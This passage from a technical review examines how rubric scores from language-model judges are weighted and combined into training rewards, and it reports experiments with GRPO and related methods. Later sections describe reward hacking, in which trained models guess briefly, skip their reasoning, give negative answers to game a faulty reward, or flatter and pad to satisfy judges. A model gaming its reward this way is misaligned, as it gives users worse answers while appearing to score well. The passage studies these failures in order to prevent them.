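| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | **79.2** |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | **80.6** | 80.1 |

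People labeled the examples for the first two tasks, while the incorrect summaries contain deliberate errors. Including products of votes added at most 1.3 points, so a weighted count of votes gave nearly all of the gain.

These gains probably overstate the value of unequal weights. A majority vote requires more than half of the judges to say yes, while the other methods estimate their own cutoff. About half of the summaries were correct, so an accuracy of 56.1% is barely better than guessing, which could easily happen if most judges were too lenient. Balasubramanian and colleagues didn't test an equally weighted count with a better cutoff. Ranking two responses by their counts requires no cutoff.

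Without labels, the method also assumes that whatever best explains the votes is the right answer. If all ten judges favour confident answers, confidence may explain the votes as well as correctness does. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the result on a small labelled set.

### Which errors weights can cancel

A developer can correct drift without human labels by standardizing or ranking the scores, and reduce redundancy by merging criteria or whitening them. Fitting weights can also do both, but near-duplicate criteria make the weights unstable when there are few labels, as happened with the 31 criteria for chatbot replies. Shared errors are harder to correct because the scores agree with one another whether the judges are right or wrong.

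Human labels help if the error affects some criteria more than others. Let $q$ be a response's quality and $\ell$ its excess length, and suppose two criteria score

$$s_1 = q + \ell, \qquad s_2 = q + 2\ell$$

With any pair of positive weights, the total still depends on length, but $2s_1 - s_2$ equals $q$ exactly. A regression on human ratings could find these weights, but it would not find them if the ratings came from a language model that also scores longer responses higher. Requiring positive weights would exclude this solution because the weight on $s_2$ is negative.

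The correction amplifies noise in the scores. If each score also contains an independent error of equal variance, weights of 2 and −1 produce ten times as much error variance as a plain average. These weights are worth using only if the variance of $\ell$ is more than twice that of the error in one score.

If length affects both criteria equally, they both equal $q + \ell$, and no weights can separate quality from length. The developer then has to add length as a separate input, as ArmoRM's verbosity correction does. Length is at least easy to measure, but if every judge misses that the person asking can't afford to follow a piece of health advice, the scores don't reflect the problem, and the developer needs a new criterion for cost.

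## Training models on the combined score

An aggregator used to rank existing responses has to be right about those responses. When it is used as a reward, training searches for whatever scores highest, so the aggregator also has to be right about responses that nobody has seen yet. If its weights are slightly wrong, training can find responses that score well because of the error.

Training on the wrong weights does limited damage in a simple case. Suppose an untrained model's criterion scores follow a bell curve, and training can move the model only a fixed distance from its starting point. Training on the wrong weights then produces $\rho$ times the improvement that the right weights would, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two weighted totals. If ten uncorrelated criteria had true weights of 1 through 10, equal weights would produce 89% of the possible improvement.

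That calculation assumes that the scores keep their original correlations, which training can change. Among ordinary responses, correct answers may tend to be clear and well organized. But a model trained on the combined score can learn to write clear, well-organized answers that are wrong, a combination that was rare in the original sample.

### How GRPO uses the score

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. The aggregator gives each response a reward $r_i$, and GRPO compares it with the rest of the group:

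$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

If all eight responses earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens easily with equally weighted yes-or-no criteria because they often produce ties.

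Dividing by $\sigma_r$ also makes small reward differences as influential as large ones. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and only one is brief. The brief answer gets an $A_i$ of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1. With continuous scores, the division can turn noise among equally good responses into a full-sized update. A variant called Dr.GRPO leaves out the division, so larger reward differences still produce larger advantages.

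### Runs that change only the weights

Yang and colleagues trained three small language models on real user prompts with GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and only the weights on the criteria differed between runs. The table shows length-corrected win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with reference answers.

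| Weights used in the reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.71 | 30.08 | 42.14 |
| Equal | 19.07 | 33.83 | 43.70 |
| Stated by a language model, averaged over repeated answers | 22.74 | 36.19 | 45.14 |
| Whitened | 20.42 | 36.48 | 45.81 |
| From comparing criteria in pairs | **23.54** | **37.66** | **46.39** |

Equal weights improved all three models, but only a third to a half as much as weights learned from comparisons did. This gap is surprisingly large because, with the same GPT-4.1-mini verdicts on fixed response pairs, the learned weights were only about one point more accurate on average than equal weights.

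One possible reason is that training repeats a small advantage over thousands of updates. Another is that unequal weights let the model learn from groups whose scores would otherwise tie. A third is that GPT-4.1 both set the importance weights and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. That can't fully explain the result, because whitened weights also beat equal weights on this benchmark and use no judgments of importance. Yang and colleagues report one result per method, with no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much chance contributed.

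Some of the improvement under equal weights seems to have come from longer responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the uncorrected win rate rose 12.5 points, from 27.79% to 40.27%, while the length-corrected rate rose less than four points.

Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison with Dr.GRPO and 4,000 user prompts. They tested the trained models on BiGGen Bench, which covers general abilities, and HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench. The scores are percentages.

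| Reward | BiGGen, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen, Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Judge's direct preference, no rubric | 78.5 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 44.1 |
| Equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Weights stated by a language model | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| Whitened weights | **82.8** | **71.1** | **61.7** | **49.3** |

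Whitened weights beat equal weights by 1.5 to 2.5 points. Stated weights had beaten equal weights on every fixed benchmark tested, but on BiGGen Bench equal weights did better for both models, by less than a point, which could be noise. Even so, a lead of one or two points on fixed pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a better trained model.

During training, Qwen3-4B's reward rose by about 150% with whitened weights, compared with 10% to 20% for older ways of writing rubrics. These increases are weak evidence of quality, because each run measured progress with its own reward, and the reward also rises steeply when a model exploits it. Qwen3-4B's BiGGen score rose by only 4.9 points with whitened weights.

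*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses stated weights, which a language model assigns to each item on a checklist. Its comparison favours checklists over reward models as a source of training rewards, but it can't isolate the effect of the weights because the two methods also differ in what they measure. Shen and colleagues argue that such weights help only when one criterion clearly dominates and the language model can identify it. Their own runs test stated weights more directly, and these finished within a point of equal weights every time.

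### Runs that change only the scores

Fan and colleagues kept the weights equal and changed the scores being summed. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. A separate model trained to evaluate writing then graded the results on WritingBench on a scale from 10 to 100. The WritingBench scores after training are averages of three runs.

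| What the reward adds up | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43.32 |
| Raw scores | 45.83 |
| Probabilities of "yes" | 48.53 |
| Clipped scores | **52.24** |

The standard deviations across runs were below half a point, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in training. Yet on fixed responses, clipping the same judge's scores had improved its accuracy at ranking pairs by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Probabilities had ranked pairs no better than raw scores, but training on them also produced a better model.

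The raw score is a log-odds, which has no upper limit. If the judge's probability of "yes" rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%, the score doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. A model can gain as much from this as from raising the probability on another criterion from 50% to 99.9%. Such extreme scores only occasionally change the ranking of existing responses, but training can push a model toward them. Clipping removes this incentive, and the limits adjust as the model changes because they are set from each new group of responses. Fan and colleagues didn't check whether their model exploited extreme scores, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

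Language models did the grading for all the results in this section so far. No one asked people whether they preferred the responses of a model trained with one aggregator to those of a model trained with another.

### How equal weights can reward guessing

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights can cause this even when each part of the reward is reasonable.

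Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and another for a brief one. If it guesses, the answer is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. If it works the problem out, the answer is correct 91% of the time but brief only 10% of the time. Guessing earns 1.10 points on average, and working the problem out earns 1.01.

This flaw would be hard to notice on fixed responses. With equal weights, a guess and a worked answer would tie in 74% of pairs, the guess would score higher in 17%, and the worked answer would score higher in 9%. But training follows the difference in average reward. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of GRPO, the model ends up always guessing, even if it starts out mostly giving worked answers. If correctness deserves nine times the weight of brevity, switching from worked answers to guesses raises the average reward by 0.09 but lowers the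 true value from 0.83 to 0.19.

Lowering the weight on brevity helps, but no positive weight is low enough for every problem. With a weight of 1 on correctness, working through the problem scores higher on average here if brevity's weight is below 0.9. On a harder problem, where working succeeds 19% of the time, the weight has to be below 0.1. GRPO adds to the difficulty on the hardest problems because it cancels out the size of the weight when every answer in a group is wrong.

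Li and colleagues then trained real models on mathematics problems. In one version of the training, they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. In another, they added a deliberately faulty reward for negative answers, which were correct for about 5% of problems. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Brief, Qwen3-1.7B | Brief, Qwen3-4B | Negative, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative, Qwen3-4B |
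|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | **48.1%** | **63.4%** | 48.1% | **63.4%** |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Equal weights, each reward standardized within the group | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Second reward counts only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | **49.4%** | 63.2% |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models stopped showing their work and gave answers of about nine tokens. Standardizing the rewards, which equal weighting normally requires, didn't help. A weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in one of four cases. On the smaller model, every weight Li and colleagues tried for negative answers, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually made almost all answers negative.

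The last row uses a gate, much like the vetoes discussed earlier. A wrong answer scores zero, a correct one scores half a point, and a correct answer that also meets the second goal scores a full point. Qwen3-4B's answers were still 44% shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy was about five points lower. Using the gate requires knowing which criterion should come first. Li and colleagues trained briefly on each reward alone and chose the one that changed the model least, which was correctness in every test.

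Programs checked these rewards, so the experiments provide no evidence about errors by LLM judges. The experiments also use extreme combinations of an easy goal and a hard one. But many rubrics also combine criteria any model can meet, such as including a heading, with one that requires solving the problem.

### When equal weights hold up in training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded mathematics answers equally for accuracy, format and length. In one run with Qwen3-4B, the total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points, close to the final total. Similar rewards don't always make accuracy collapse.

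Across three mathematics benchmarks, that model's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. When the accuracy reward's weight was doubled relative to each of the other rewards, average accuracy fell only to 45.9%. It rose to 60.7% when the weights changed during training, increasing for whichever reward was lagging, unstable or no longer improving.

The harm from equal weights depended on the algorithm and the model. With PPO, an older method that doesn't standardize rewards within a group, equal weights gave 54.3%, slightly below the starting point. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, which began at 8.5%, GRPO with equal weights raised accuracy to 15.9%, not far below the 18.6% from changing weights.

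Yuan and colleagues also ran a test closer to an LLM judge with a rubric. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated. On new prompts, the models trained with equal weights averaged 78.9 and 81.0, respectively, while those trained with changing weights averaged 79.5 and 81.6. The small differences fit the earlier calculations, in which the choice of weights mattered little when criteria were correlated. But ArmoRM supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the test couldn't detect responses that ArmoRM scored too highly.

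### Gaming the criteria themselves

Better weights don't help if a response can satisfy the criteria without being good. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. Other known ways for a model to raise its score include flattering the user, praising its own answer within the response, and padding. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants biases in the judge to study how models learn to exploit them during training.

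*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking by evaluating trained models with three strong judges from other model families. Sometimes the training judge gives credit for a criterion that the stronger judges mark as unmet. A better training judge greatly reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In other cases the verdicts are right but the rubric leaves out something important. Judges that used the rubric then preferred the trained model, while judges that gave an overall verdict without it preferred the original model.

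Because of that disagreement, developers may want to track the overall verdict during training without including it in the reward, even if the criterion sum predicts preferences better on ordinary responses. If the sum keeps rising while the verdict falls, the model may be exploiting the rubric, though only human raters can confirm which score is right.

Two proposed remedies change how the criteria are combined. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) arranges criteria in a hierarchy instead of adding them in a flat sum, and separately handles critical failures, such as endless repetition or answering in the wrong language. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step and scores every response to a prompt on the criteria that remain.

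Random removal makes it harder to fit a template to one fixed checklist, but it doesn't change the template's average score. If every criterion is equally likely to stay, a template that meets six of ten criteria still scores 60% on average over many steps, as it would under equal weights. Its failure in a test by Li and colleagues is therefore unsurprising. They applied random removal to a reward for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The trained models exploited the two easier rewards, and their accuracy fell severely.

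### Would fitted or neural aggregators be harder to game?

None of these training runs compares equal weights with weights fitted to human labels, or with a neural aggregator, on the same judge scores. The unequal weights came from language models, correlations between criteria, hand-set ratios or training progress. Gaming was most visible with equal weights, but researchers also tested equal weights most often. A fixed 0.9-to-0.1 weighting failed nearly as badly in three of four cases.

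Fitted weights would probably help where equal weights give too much credit for a criterion that is easy to satisfy. If people care much more about correctness than about headings, a regression can learn that from their ratings. But the regression is fitted to a fixed set of responses, and training changes the responses a model gives. Sprejer and colleagues' aggregator gave harmlessness little importance, so a model trained on it could become more harmful while losing almost no reward.

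Negative weights carry a similar risk. Bang and colleagues' weights for Amazon reviews favour length and penalize consistency. They may help predict votes for existing reviews, but a model trained to maximize that score would be rewarded for writing long, inconsistent reviews.

A neural aggregator could learn a gate, but it could also give high rewards to combinations of scores that never appeared in its training data, and a model trained on those rewards would tend to produce responses with those combinations. With either kind of aggregator, the natural precaution is to collect human labels on the model's new responses during training and refit the aggregator, which costs far more than labelling one fixed set.
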